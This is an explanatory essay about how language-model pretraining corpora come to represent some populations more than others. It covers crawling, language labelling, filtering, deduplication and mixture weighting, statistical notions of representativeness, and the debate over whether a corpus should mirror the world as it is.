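# Who decides what population a language model's training data should represent

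## Where the choice of population is made in building a model

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of existing text, called its corpus. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the words or pieces of words into which software splits it, and recent corpora run to trillions of tokens. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, by far the larger, the model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the ones before it. In post-training, the developer trains it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which shapes how it responds to users.

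No corpus contains everything people write, let alone what they only say aloud, so every corpus represents some people more than others. Curation means choosing which text goes in and in what proportion, and it includes choosing to take whatever is at hand. The target population of a corpus is the people, texts or views that its makers intend it to represent. Even if they never write down a target, a series of technical steps determines what population the corpus represents, and any of those steps can add or remove a group of speakers without anyone mentioning the group.

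Suppose a farmer near Aberdeen asks on a small local forum why a tractor won't start. The farmer writes in Doric, the Scots dialect of north-east Scotland, in which "fit" means "what" and "far" means "where".

### From the web to a language label

Developers seldom gather the whole web themselves. Many start from the free archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose crawler visits web pages and saves copies. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), one two-week crawl that month collected 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains. This is still only a sample of the web, and Common Crawl generally saves a subset of any one site, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The crawler prioritises addresses by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the well-linked core of the web. A forum that few other sites link to ranks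 low, so the crawler may save a handful of its pages or none. The forum's owner can also block the crawler with two lines in a robots.txt file.

So the farmer's post depends on a ranking rule, other people's linking habits and one site owner. The ranking rule is a poor guide to quality. In the experiments of *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), choosing sites by centrality gathered far fewer high-quality pages than the best possible choice, and under one quality measure it did worse than choosing at random. Centrality also varies with a site's main language, so ranking by links partly selects by language. According to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl are in an African language, and the archive recognises only 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages.

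Next, software strips each page to plain text, and a classifier guesses the language and attaches a confidence score. The classifier can only choose among the labels it has. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *FineWeb2*, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl, point out that text in a language with no label will "either be removed or misclassified as some other language". They chose GlotLID, which has 1,880 labels, compared with 176 in one common classifier.

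Scots has a standard language code and Doric does not, so a classifier can at best label the post Scots, and it may well label it English. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set of hard cases, uses the term *language cousins* for neighbours such as Czech and Slovak, where some sentences are correct in both languages. Two earlier audits found that labelling the smaller cousin as the more prominent one is among the most common errors in web corpora.

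Language classifiers do worse on this kind of text than their published scores suggest. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight classifiers on six test sets. None scored above 75% on all six, on a measure that combines how much of a language the classifier finds with how often its label is right. Even in English, accuracy drops on social media and on non-standard varieties. For many small languages, the only training text available is religious, which is little help in identifying text on other subjects, such as farming. Native speakers disagree too. Of the 2,043 lines that volunteers gave two conflicting labels, 1,218 got labels for two different kinds of Arabic. The boundary between varieties is partly a convention, and the people who draw up the label set have to choose where to put it.

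The data team then decides what to do with the label. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, describes each stage of its pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its open model. Its web filter keeps only documents that the classifier identifies as English, so the farmer's post would be removed if it were correctly labelled Scots and kept only if it were mistaken for English. The FineWeb2 pipeline sets a minimum confidence score for each language, based on the spread of scores in that language. For Swahili, the minimum that produced the best model removed almost 65% of the text with that label. In about a third of its roughly 1,900 languages, where text in other languages had leaked in, the pipeline also drops pages that lack words typical of the language, unless the web address suggests that they belong. A post in Doric that mostly used words shared with English could fail that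 test.

### Filters and duplicates

Simple rules then filter the remaining pages. The Olmo team discards documents that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols, or repeat themselves. The length rule alone could remove a two-line question about a tractor. Penedo and colleagues also require each page to contain at least two of the language's most common words. They collect those words mainly from Wikipedia and similar reference text, and a forum written in dialect may spell them differently.

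The next step is a quality score. The Olmo team trained its quality classifier on good examples, which were chatbot conversations and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and bad examples, which were a 30-gigabyte sample of ordinary web pages. The classifier therefore measures how closely a text resembles the good examples. The farmer's post has a forum's question-and-answer form in its favour, but its spelling probably counts against it. Many developers also filter for toxicity, meaning abusive or obscene text. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, dropped pages containing words on a block list, regardless of what those words mean in a particular community. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that most of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African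 American Language.

Deduplication removes repeated text, since a model gains little from reading the same page many times. It rarely removes a unique post, but it can change the post's relative weight. Penedo and colleagues keep one copy of each cluster of near-identical pages, then repeat some documents up to ten times depending on the size of their cluster. The cluster sizes whose pages fail the filters least often get the most repeats. Pages that nobody had copied appear only once, and in most of the languages they checked, these pages failed more often than average. A news item that other sites had copied a few times could thus appear ten times, while the farmer's post appears once.

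In the Olmo pipeline, the first round of filters cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. Deduplication cut those to 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion contributed text to the final mix. Many of the excluded documents were repeat captures of the same page, so the share of distinct writing lost was smaller than the share of documents lost.

### How often the model sees a page

The makeup of the training text depends on more than which documents survive, because developers don't use every source at its natural size. Mixture weights, which add up to one, set how much of the training text comes from each source or topic. If a developer uses R training tokens in total and gives source i a weight of p<sub>i</sub>, the model trains on p<sub>i</sub> × R tokens from that source. In the Olmo 3 mix, mathematical web pages made up about 0.4% of the available pool and 2.6% of the training text, so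 the model trained on them between four and five times on average. Computer code tripled in size, while general web pages fell from about 87% of the pool to 76% of the mix.

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind those weights. Developers often tune weights by hand or try many combinations, which is slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues instead train many small models, each on a different mixture, and score them on 52 tasks covering mathematics, code and commonsense questions. They fit a formula that predicts the score from the weights, then choose the weights with the best predicted score. The Olmo team's version divided the web into 24 topics, and the resulting mixture strongly favoured science, mathematics, technology and software. When the team used tests that stressed a different ability, the mixture shifted to suit them.

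The farmer's post competes with other pages in whichever topic covers farm machinery. None of the 24 categories is a region or a dialect, so raising the share of Doric with this method would require adding a category for it. Within each topic, the team also repeats high-scoring pages and discards low-scoring ones. In its published example curve, the bottom 40% of pages disappear and the top 5% appear seven times. The team considers a source for pretraining only if it could supply enough tokens to affect the model's abilities, and a complete archive of Doric forums would almost certainly be too small.

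In later stages, developers use much less text and choose it more deliberately. Between pretraining and post-training, the Olmo team adds 100 billion selected tokens. Forum writing does enter at this stage, as multiple-choice questions that another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote from posts in academically relevant sections of Reddit. In post-training, developers commission or select sample answers, and raters compare the model's replies under the developer's instructions. A model trained on some Doric in pretraining can still learn in post-training that good answers are in standard English.

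### Why benchmark scores settle most of this

The people who make these decisions are mostly engineers and researchers on a data team, and their reasons are practical. Mi, Shan and colleagues estimate in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) that properly testing one cleaning strategy, by training a full model on the result, takes thousands of GPU hours. Teams therefore train small models and look for scores that distinguish better corpora from worse ones early and reliably. Penedo and colleagues examined 197 candidate tests in nine trial languages and kept 84, choosing those whose scores rose steadily during training, carried little noise and beat chance early on. These criteria are sensible for choosing tests, but they have no bearing on whose writing the corpus contains. The team acknowledges that its tests do not measure bias or diversity.

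The method does not inherently work against speakers of smaller languages. Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages the team compared, which is a real gain for the people who speak them. But the method can overlook groups that no test covers. If every Doric page vanished, a score built from mathematics, code and commonsense questions would hardly change, and the team would have no reason to investigate. The corpus can also keep a language while losing most of what its speakers write. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 language collections, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

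"Quality" filters may not always pick the most useful text, even by the engineers' own standard. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviews results in which training on unfiltered text overtook training on filtered text once the filtered text ran short and had to be repeated. Some of what filters discard is therefore useful even to a developer who cares only about a model's scores.

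### When an AI agent does the choosing

During 2026 several groups handed parts of this work to AI agents, meaning language models that write and run code, then revise it based on the results. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a pool of 400 billion tokens and had it write programs to pick about 2.6% of the documents. After each attempt, the agent received the score of small models trained on its selection. Overnight it found a recipe that beat three human-designed methods at predicting unseen text, at all five model sizes tested. But a random draw from the same pool did almost as well on that measure, and slightly better at the largest size. People had already filtered the pool heavily and restricted it to English, so most of the choice of population seems to have been made before the agent started.

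The same holds for the system of Mi and colleagues, in which one model looks for defects in sample documents, another writes cleaning instructions, a third applies them and a fourth scores the result out of ten. The loop ran for 30 rounds on each category of text, and a model trained on the output scored higher on average across 18 benchmarks than models trained on established corpora. The researchers had sorted web text into five types, including social media, but used only the academic type in their experiment. That human decision excluded the farmer's post. Inside the loop, the models decided what counted as a defect, and all four came from OpenAI.

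Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, trained a small model to decide, for each passage, whether to delete it, leave it alone or have another model clean it up, which can include repairing grammar. They set a low standard for escaping deletion, so that salvageable text could be cleaned up instead. Cleaning may be the most likely outcome for a Doric post, because software that mistakes dialect for faulty English would correct it. The records would then show the passage as kept. Two rival methods that rewrite everything did poorly on several tests of language understanding, and Huang and colleagues think this is probably because rewriting reduces linguistic variety.

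Agents have also begun to run the whole cycle of proposing, training and revising. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose coding agents choose 10,000 training examples from 665,000 for a model that handles images and text. Within ten rounds the agents roughly matched the published methods, and the best agent beat them. Left to themselves, the agents mostly adjusted source proportions, length limits and random seeds, which in a text corpus determine how much of each group's writing is included. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which covers the post-training stage, the agent writes principles for good data, searches the public datasets on Hugging Face, downloads what it wants, trains the model and revises its principles based on the scores.

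In all of these systems people still set the goal, the budget and the pool, but the agent now writes the many small rules in between, which a data team used to write and could have explained if asked. That makes the goal matter more, because an agent will search for whatever raises its score. If the score included how well the model understands Scots, the same overnight search would presumably look for Scots. In the recipes Meng and colleagues obtained, a third to a half of the selected data is drawn at random, which preserves breadth, but only the breadth of an English pool.

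People other than engineers and their software could also decide what population a corpus should represent. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, proposed a stewardship organisation in which rights holders and the people whose language is at stake would help make decisions about a multilingual corpus. They warned that those who write standards first tend to put their own interests first. Any such body would need some idea of what the corpus should represent, and there are three main options. A corpus could represent the world as it is, so that the model learns from what people write and believe. It could represent the world as it ought to be, with the effects of past exclusion and prejudice corrected. Or it could represent the people of one jurisdiction, with their languages, laws and institutions.

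## What it means for a corpus to represent a population

Comparing these options requires knowing what it means for a corpus to represent a population, and "representative" has no single meaning. Kruskal and Mosteller (1979) began a series of papers on how people use the word with *Representative sampling*. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six uses that Kruskal and Mosteller found. Sometimes "representative" is only praise for the data, and sometimes it stands in for a sampling method that the writer describes later. It can also mean that nothing biased the selection, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that it is a typical or ideal case, or that it covers every part of the population.

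Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that machine learning researchers still use "representative" as praise. One 2021 dataset consists of questions about time drawn from Wikipedia. Its creators described it as representative of "all the possible temporal-sensitive information" but gave no argument for this.

### Four senses that matter for a corpus

Under proportional match, a corpus is a miniature of the target population, with each group making up the same share of both. If one person in fifty speaks Scots, one token in fifty is Scots.

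Coverage means that every group has enough text for the model to serve it, whatever its share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname this sense "Noah's Ark". In survey work, one observation from each part of the population can count as coverage. A language model needs far more than that to learn a language, so how much text is enough depends on the model and on what people want from it.

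A typical case is a single example that stands for many. This is probably the riskiest sense of representation, because people tend to pick the case they admire. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, discuss *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they also wanted one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Black residents out of their results, yet newspapers and churches treated the book as a portrait of the country. A quality filter trained on pages a developer chose carries the same risk.

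Finally, a sample can be representative in the sense that conclusions drawn from it hold for the population. Its proportions need not match the population's, as long as whoever uses it knows how they differ and can allow for the difference.

### Why no sample matches on everything

In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that governments could study part of a population instead of all of it. Some members thought this dangerous. According to *Sample representation in the social sciences*, the sceptics mainly complained that nothing justified generalising from the part to the whole.

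Kiaer asked his critics to imagine two barrels, one small and one very large. If samples drawn from each in every direction show practically the same contents, he argued, one may examine only the small barrel more closely and draw conclusions about the unknown contents of the large one. Chasalow and Levy call the hope behind this the universal representativeness ideal, in which a sample matches its population proportionally on every variable at once. This is attractive because data collected for one purpose could then serve any other, which is also what developers want from a pretraining corpus.

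A sample cannot be a perfect miniature of its population, for three reasons. Nobody can check that the two match on a characteristic that nobody has measured in the population. Matching each characteristic separately is also not enough, because the combinations have to match too, and these multiply quickly. Ten characteristics with five possible values each make 9,765,625 combinations, more than the number of people in Austria. Finally, if a population contained a perfect miniature of itself, that miniature should contain one as well, and so on down to a sample too small to represent anything.

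Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that a team trying to balance the pictures of people in ImageNet, a large image collection, could do so for only one attribute at a time. Balancing race and gender together left too few pictures in some groups.

In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", which Chasalow and Levy retell, a group of idealists sets out to convene a congress that will represent everyone on Earth. One member, Alejandro Glencoe, could represent cattlemen, but also Uruguayans, men with red beards and people sitting in armchairs. The group wonders whether one engineer can represent all engineers, including those of New Zealand. The only adequate congress turns out to be the world itself. By the same reasoning, a corpus that matched humanity on every variable would have to contain everything anyone has ever said or written.

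Somebody therefore has to choose the variables. A variable may be worth choosing because it predicts something the user of the data wants to know, or because it matters socially or politically. Having a red beard probably does neither. The dialect of farmers near Aberdeen may predict almost nothing about a model's mathematics score but still matter a lot to the farmers.

### From a representative sample to a representative method

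In the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani tried to build something close to the miniature population Kiaer had described. The government was about to destroy the original sheets of the 1921 census, and they wanted to keep a sample of about 15% that researchers could use for any later purpose. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics matched the national ones. Neyman (1934) reviewed the result in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. The seven averages matched well, but averages on other characteristics often did not. The spread of values around the averages matched even less well, including for the seven characteristics.

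Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning. Neyman thought it did, but his exact definition was of a representative method. He called a method of sampling and estimation representative if, whatever the population is like, it lets the statistician attach to each estimate an interval and a limit on how often such intervals will miss the true value. Random selection can provide this guarantee because the statistician knows each unit's chance of entering the sample, though any one sample may still be lopsided.

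Under this definition, a sampling method can be representative even if the sample does not match the population's proportions. Neyman divided the population into strata, such as regions, and asked how many units to draw from each. If stratum i contains M<sub>i</sub> units, and S<sub>i</sub> measures how much the quantity of interest varies among them, the most precise estimate for the whole population comes from making the sample size m<sub>i</sub> proportional to M<sub>i</sub> × S<sub>i</sub>. For example, if two regions are the same size but incomes vary three times as much in one, the best sample takes three quarters of its units from that region.

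Neyman warned that adjusting each stratum's share of the sample works only if the statistician knows in advance what the survey will measure, and that a wrong adjustment can be worse than none. When data are meant for general use and their later uses are unknown, as with the Italian census sample, he advised sampling each stratum in proportion to its size.

The uses of a pretraining corpus are unusually hard to predict, but that supports proportional match less than it seems to. Neyman wanted a precise figure for the whole population, whereas someone who writes in a small language cares how well the model handles that language. Pollsters who oversample a small region also weight its answers down before publishing a national figure, while developers who oversample a language normally make no such correction, because they want the model to learn more of it.

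By Neyman's definition, a web corpus does not come from a representative method for any population of speakers, because no one can calculate the chance that a given person's words will pass the crawler's ranking, the language classifier and the filters. Adding more pages does not help. The pollster George Gallup drew a similar lesson from the *Literary Digest*, a magazine whose poll failed publicly in the US election of 1936. He blamed the failure on attention to sample size at the expense of representativeness.

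Epidemiologists have a looser standard that suits corpora better. Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, count a study as representative if either its estimate or its interpretation carries over to the target population. In one of their examples, an antiviral drug reduced the amount of coronavirus in mice carrying human lung tissue. The conclusion that the drug works can plausibly carry over to people, but the size of the effect cannot. Similarly, a corpus of Swahili newspapers might teach a model verb grammar that applies to Swahili speakers in general but give it a false idea of how many of them hold some political view.

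Rudolph and colleagues also note that findings within each group can carry over to the population even when the sample's group sizes do not match it. Coverage can therefore be defended on grounds of inference as well as fairness, because a corpus with plenty of good text from each group can support conclusions about each of them. In either case, they argue, calling a sample representative is meaningless without saying which population it represents.

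### What to count

Defining the population a corpus represents means choosing a unit, and different units define different populations. Linguists building research corpora faced this problem long before large language models existed. Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in corpus design*, treats defining the target population as part of the design and weighs proportional sampling of a language against stratified sampling. A corpus sampled in proportion to what people produce each day would be mostly conversation, with hardly any law, fiction or news. It would match ordinary usage but be of little help to anyone studying the range of the language. Biber therefore favoured sampling across registers, the kinds of language used in particular situations.

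The speaker is the obvious unit to count when deciding what a training corpus should represent. Counting speakers gives a farmer near Aberdeen the same weight as a newspaper columnist, but it requires a rule for people who speak more than one language. If the farmer speaks Doric and English, he could count towards either or both. English has far more second-language speakers than native ones, so its proportional share of a corpus is much larger if both groups count.

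Counting texts written gives the most weight to the people who write most and none to people who only talk. Counting texts read favours columnists even more, since thousands of people may read one column. A pipeline that deduplicates, keeping one copy of a news agency story however many newspapers printed it, implicitly counts texts written rather than texts read.

Developers budget in tokens, but equal numbers of tokens can hold unequal amounts of writing in different languages. The software that splits text into tokens learns from a sample of text, and it tends to cut languages that were rare in that sample into more and shorter pieces. In *UniMax*, a study of how to divide training among languages, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) counted characters to avoid depending on that sample. Characters are also uneven, since a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

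Opinions are especially hard to count in a corpus. A corpus could include each language in exact proportion to its number of speakers and still contain mainly the views of the few people who post often. A text may also state an opinion to attack it, so even a perfect count of the sentences that express a view would not show how many people hold it.

In *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) define a variety of language as a population of texts that share some external facts about who produced them, in what setting and in what period. Doric posts on farming forums in the 2020s would be one variety, and English as a whole is another. They claim that every language model is a model of the variety its corpus represents, even if the corpus represents it badly and nobody knows which variety it is. They were more specific in the paper's 2024 preprint,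 where they wrote that any collection of texts represents at least the smallest variety that contains all of it. A few transcripts and emails from Great Britain would therefore represent British English, though not very well.

Taken alone, the claim doesn't rule out any corpus, since any collection of text represents something. It is useful because it replaces the vague complaint that a corpus is unrepresentative with the answerable question of how far the variety in the corpus differs from the variety the developer wants to model. Grieve and colleagues think many of the problems of language models come from that difference. To close the gap, developers need to know beforehand what the target variety consists of, including its dialects, so that they can sample each part. Developers who sort web pages only by topic lack that knowledge. Their filters also select pages by features of the text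 itself, whereas a variety depends on facts about people and settings. The result is a skewed sample of written English on the web, which is hard to describe as a fair sample of any narrower variety.

### Measuring the mismatch between languages

For whole languages, at least, there is a simple measure. Chung and colleagues define the representation ratio of a language as its share of the training text divided by its share of the world's people, counting native speakers:

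R = (t<sub>l</sub> / T) ÷ (s<sub>l</sub> / w)

Here t<sub>l</sub> is the amount of training text in language l, T is the total amount in all languages, s<sub>l</sub> is the number of native speakers of l, and w is the world's population. A ratio of 1 means that the language's share of the text equals its native speakers' share of the population. A ratio of 2 means that its share of the text is twice as large as that, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is half as large.

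Chung and colleagues applied the formula to mT5, a multilingual model that Google researchers published in 2021. Its languages ranged from 7 times under-represented to more than 900 times over-represented, excluding Esperanto and Latin, whose ratios were even higher because they have few or no native speakers. The five most under-represented languages in the model were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, each with at least 50 million native speakers, while European languages tended to have high ratios. Odia, an Indian language with 33 million native speakers, was not in the model, so its ratio was zero. These figures are dated, but they show how large the mismatch could be even in a model whose makers meant it to serve about a hundred languages and had already raised the share of the smaller ones.

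The ratio depends on language labels, which can be badly wrong. An audit found that only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi in mC4, the corpus used to train mT5, were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest were not language at all. The ratio also does not reflect whether the text is varied or mostly scripture, or whether the model sees new text or the same pages repeatedly.

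### One country, five samples

In a hypothetical country, 70% of people speak language A, 25% speak B and 5% speak C. A developer has 950 billion tokens of text in A, 8 billion in B and 0.4 billion in C, but can train on only 100 billion tokens. The table compares five ways of dividing those 100 billion tokens among the languages. The denominator of the ratio is each language's share of the country's population.

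| How the developer divides the budget | Billions of tokens for A, B, C | Passes through the available text of A, B, C | Representation ratios of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By available text | 99.1, 0.8, 0.04 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.42, 0.03, 0.008 |
| By temperature (3.33) | 74.9, 17.8, 7.3 | 0.08, 2.2, 18 | 1.07, 0.71, 1.45 |
| By speakers | 70, 25, 5 | 0.07, 3.1, 12.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Equally | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0.04, 4.2, 83 | 0.48, 1.33, 6.67 |
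| By UniMax, at most 10 passes | 48, 48, 4 | 0.05, 6, 10 | 0.69, 1.92, 0.8 |

Sampling in proportion to available text makes the training data represent what people have put online. Language C then gets about 42 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what it would get if tokens were allocated by number of speakers. A developer who draws pages at random from the pool, without considering language, samples this way.

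Temperature sampling was the standard remedy when Chung and colleagues wrote. It raises each language's share of the available text to the power 1/τ, where τ is the "temperature", and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and higher values flatten them. mT5's training used 3.33. In this example, that setting gives shares fairly close to the speakers' shares, but only by coincidence, because the formula doesn't use the number of speakers. If C had ten times as much text and the same number of speakers, its share would rise.

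Sampling languages in proportion to their number of speakers matches the population, but the model then trains on all the text in language B about three times and all the text in language C 12.5 times, but only about 7% of the text in language A. Equal sampling gives each language the same share of the training data, however many people speak it, and the model then trains on all the text in C about 83 times.

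Repetition on that scale does harm. With mT5's temperature and its budget of a trillion tokens, training passed over the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times. Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes at the same temperature but with an eighth of that budget, and so with far fewer repeats, then tested them on Yoruba text held back from training. Overfitting, in which a model learns its training pages at the expense of new ones, was not obvious at 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), slight at 3.7 billion and plain at 13 billion. In a longer run, with half of the full budget, even the smallest model began to overfit. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise private material, and the speakers of C would bear most of that risk.

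UniMax, which Chung and colleagues proposed, limits the repeats. It goes through the languages in order, from least text to most, and gives each an equal share of the remaining budget, up to a limit of N readings of that language's text. With N set to 10, an equal share for C would be 33.3 billion tokens, but ten readings come to only 4 billion, so C gets 4 billion. That leaves 96 billion for A and B. B's share of 48 billion is below its limit of 80 billion, so B gets 48 billion, and so does A.

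The result is a form of coverage. On a question-answering benchmark in nine languages, Chung and colleagues compared their 13-billion-parameter UniMax model with one trained in proportion to the available text. The average score rose from 82.2 to 84.4, and the Bengali score from 83.8 to 89.5. The English score fell only from 79.1 to 78.1, although the English share of the training text was cut from 47.7% to about 1.5%. The experiment suggests that a language with abundant text can have a much smaller share of the training with little loss in performance, but it tested only nine of the corpus's 101 languages, and the models were small by present standards.

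However, limiting repeats can reduce coverage. In a test on the smallest model, allowing no repeats scored slightly better than allowing five or ten, but in the example, a cap of one would leave C with 0.4 billion tokens. The outcome also depends on the developer's computing budget. If the budget grew tenfold to a trillion tokens and the cap stayed at 10, C would still get 4 billion tokens, B would get 80 billion, and A would get the other 916 billion. C's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.08. At that budget, only new text in C or a higher cap could raise it.

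A developer could call any of these samples representative. The first is proportional to the available text, the third is proportional to the number of speakers, and equal sampling gives every language the same share. UniMax samples languages as equally as its limit on repetition allows. Chung and colleagues ask whether the language is the right unit, and suggest further study of methods that treat each speaker equally.

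### Being like people and acting for them

The choice between these samples also depends on what representation is for. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between representing people by resembling them and representing them by acting on their behalf. A randomly drawn jury pool represents a district because it resembles the district, while a lawyer represents a client by pursuing the client's interests and need not resemble the client. Chasalow and Levy class statistical representativeness as representation by resemblance.

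US crop statistics shifted from one kind of representation to another, from informants chosen for their judgement to a sample that resembled farmers as a whole. In 1862 the *American Agriculturist*, worried that speculators were misleading farmers about harvests, asked readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to estimate the local crops. The new US Department of Agriculture soon took over the method and built a network of volunteers, whom it valued because they knew more than the average farmer. In the 1920s, after errors that arose partly because neighbours misled the volunteers, the department began asking farmers to report only on their own farms. It then mattered whether those farmers resembled the rest, and the eventual solution was random sampling. This ended the long relationships with volunteers, and by the New Deal of the 1930s the figures served government planners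 more than farmers.

A corpus that gives language C exactly 5% of its tokens resembles the country's population. A developer who gives C more than that, so that the model can serve its speakers, makes the corpus resemble the population less but could claim to be acting on the speakers' behalf. In politics, that claim usually rests on authority that people have given and can withdraw, and C's speakers have given the developer none. The developer also can't assume that they want more of their text in the corpus. Chasalow and Levy point to a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us" and to the worry that collecting more data about people exposes them to surveillance and exploitation. Someone acting in the interest of a group with good reason to fear this might aim for a representation ratio of zero.

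## The first target: the world as it is

A corpus that represents the world as it is would keep people's writing as they wrote it, including the insults, prejudices and mistakes. The best-known argument for this comes from the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg's *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a reply to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In that paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that large, unexamined collections of web text over-represent the views of dominant groups, and that models trained on them repeat and amplify those views. Goldberg agreed with most of the paper but objected that it took one political view for granted when it described how a language model should behave.

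### Goldberg's argument

Goldberg argues that a language model meant to model human language should "reflect how the language is actually being used". Scholars use such models to compare bodies of text and to study past societies through their writings. A historian whose model had lost a period's prejudices would get a false picture of that period.

The way people use language includes slurs and bias, as well as habits that many speakers don't notice, such as saying "woman doctors". Goldberg points out that Charles Bukowski wrote misogynist stories and that the Wu-Tang Clan use the n-word in their lyrics, and asks why a model that writes stories or lyrics shouldn't be able to do the same.

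There is also a practical reason to keep this material. A model that has never seen a slur can't recognise one, so an abuse filter built on that model would let very abusive messages through. Experiments comparing models trained with and without toxic text have since given this premise some support.

Goldberg accepts that slurs are out of place in many settings, maybe most, but doubts that the language model itself should be changed to prevent them. Application makers can block unwanted output case by case, so one model could serve both a crime novelist and a school.

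His last premise was that building a model of the world as it should be is a political act, because groups disagree about how the world should be. He thought the beliefs in the paper were North American and left-leaning. He asked people only to acknowledge that a model reflecting its data is also a legitimate goal, not to give up those beliefs. He suggested there might be two kinds of language model, each valid for its own uses.

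Part of the dispute may rest on a misreading. Two people who commented on Goldberg's piece thought Bender and colleagues had listed risks for developers to consider, rather than rules. Goldberg had already added a note saying that anyone who read the paper that way probably agreed with him. Bender and colleagues explicitly recommend that developers choose their text deliberately and collect only as much as they can document.

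### Replies

In the most serious reply, critics accept that a model should reflect language use but question whether web text does. One commenter relayed Bender's point that web text is not a natural sample of how people use language. Another, writing as Madame Pratolungo, noticed that Goldberg had contrasted "the data as it is" with "the world as we believe it should be". That contrast substitutes the scrapable part of the internet for the world.

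Goldberg answered in April 2021 that he had chosen the word "data" on purpose. The text of Reddit, a large discussion site, reflects how people use language on Reddit, and he had never claimed that it reflected anything more. This makes his argument much easier to defend but much narrower. It supports a model that mirrors its corpus, whatever the corpus is, and leaves the choice of corpus to the developer. Goldberg also conceded that current models probably don't mirror their corpora, since they exaggerate common patterns and underrepresent rare ones.

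Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, accepts Goldberg's argument when the goal is research, since someone who studies social biases should not delete the racist comments first. But most people in the field build systems to perform a task, and the natural distribution may be of no use to them. Most questions people ask in daily life are about the time and the weather, so a faithful sample of them would be poor training data for a question-answering system.

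An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper defended uncurated text differently, arguing that training sets are now so large that they are not samples but "the entire data universe". If that were true, nobody would need to ask whether training sets were representative. Rogers replies that this universe is much smaller than everything people say and write. People speak far more than they write, and much of what they write is on closed platforms such as Facebook. They also differ in their access to technology and in their power to defend their privacy and copyright. Rogers hopes nobody ever collects the rest, because doing so would raise serious ethical and legal problems.

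Every corpus is a sample, and Rogers argues that taking a convenient one is an act of curation. Developers can decide only how much thought to put into that curation. Models also change the language they learn from, because people pick up words and habits from what they hear and read, some of which now comes from machines.

This weakens Goldberg's political premise, because a developer who leaves the text alone has also made a choice with political effects. Bender and colleagues similarly argue that defining inappropriate language is political even when developers keep to the status quo. Still, the premise is partly right. Another commenter on Goldberg's piece warned that choosing text by hand can replace random bias with the researcher's own. Someone who thinks Reddit is trash, for example, will decide that a small sample of it is enough. A crude rule such as "take whatever the crawler finds"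 is hard to adjust to suit one's own politics. But developers don't follow that rule, since ordinary pipelines filter text by language, quality and toxicity.

### Four meanings of "the world as it is"

People who want a corpus to show the world as it is may want it to reflect how people speak, what crawlers find on the web, what opinions people hold, or what is true. A corpus can reflect one of these accurately and the others poorly.

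Web text is a poor match for language as people speak it, because most language is conversation that nobody records. Its mix of languages also differs from the mix people speak. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English, which fewer than one person in five speaks. A corpus can be far more skewed. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the multilingual corpus mC4 contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

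The web as crawlers find it is the easiest of the four targets to mirror. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared a billion tokens from a 2025 Common Crawl release with the million most visited sites. The two had a similar mix of languages and subjects, except that the Common Crawl sample had less adult content and more German.

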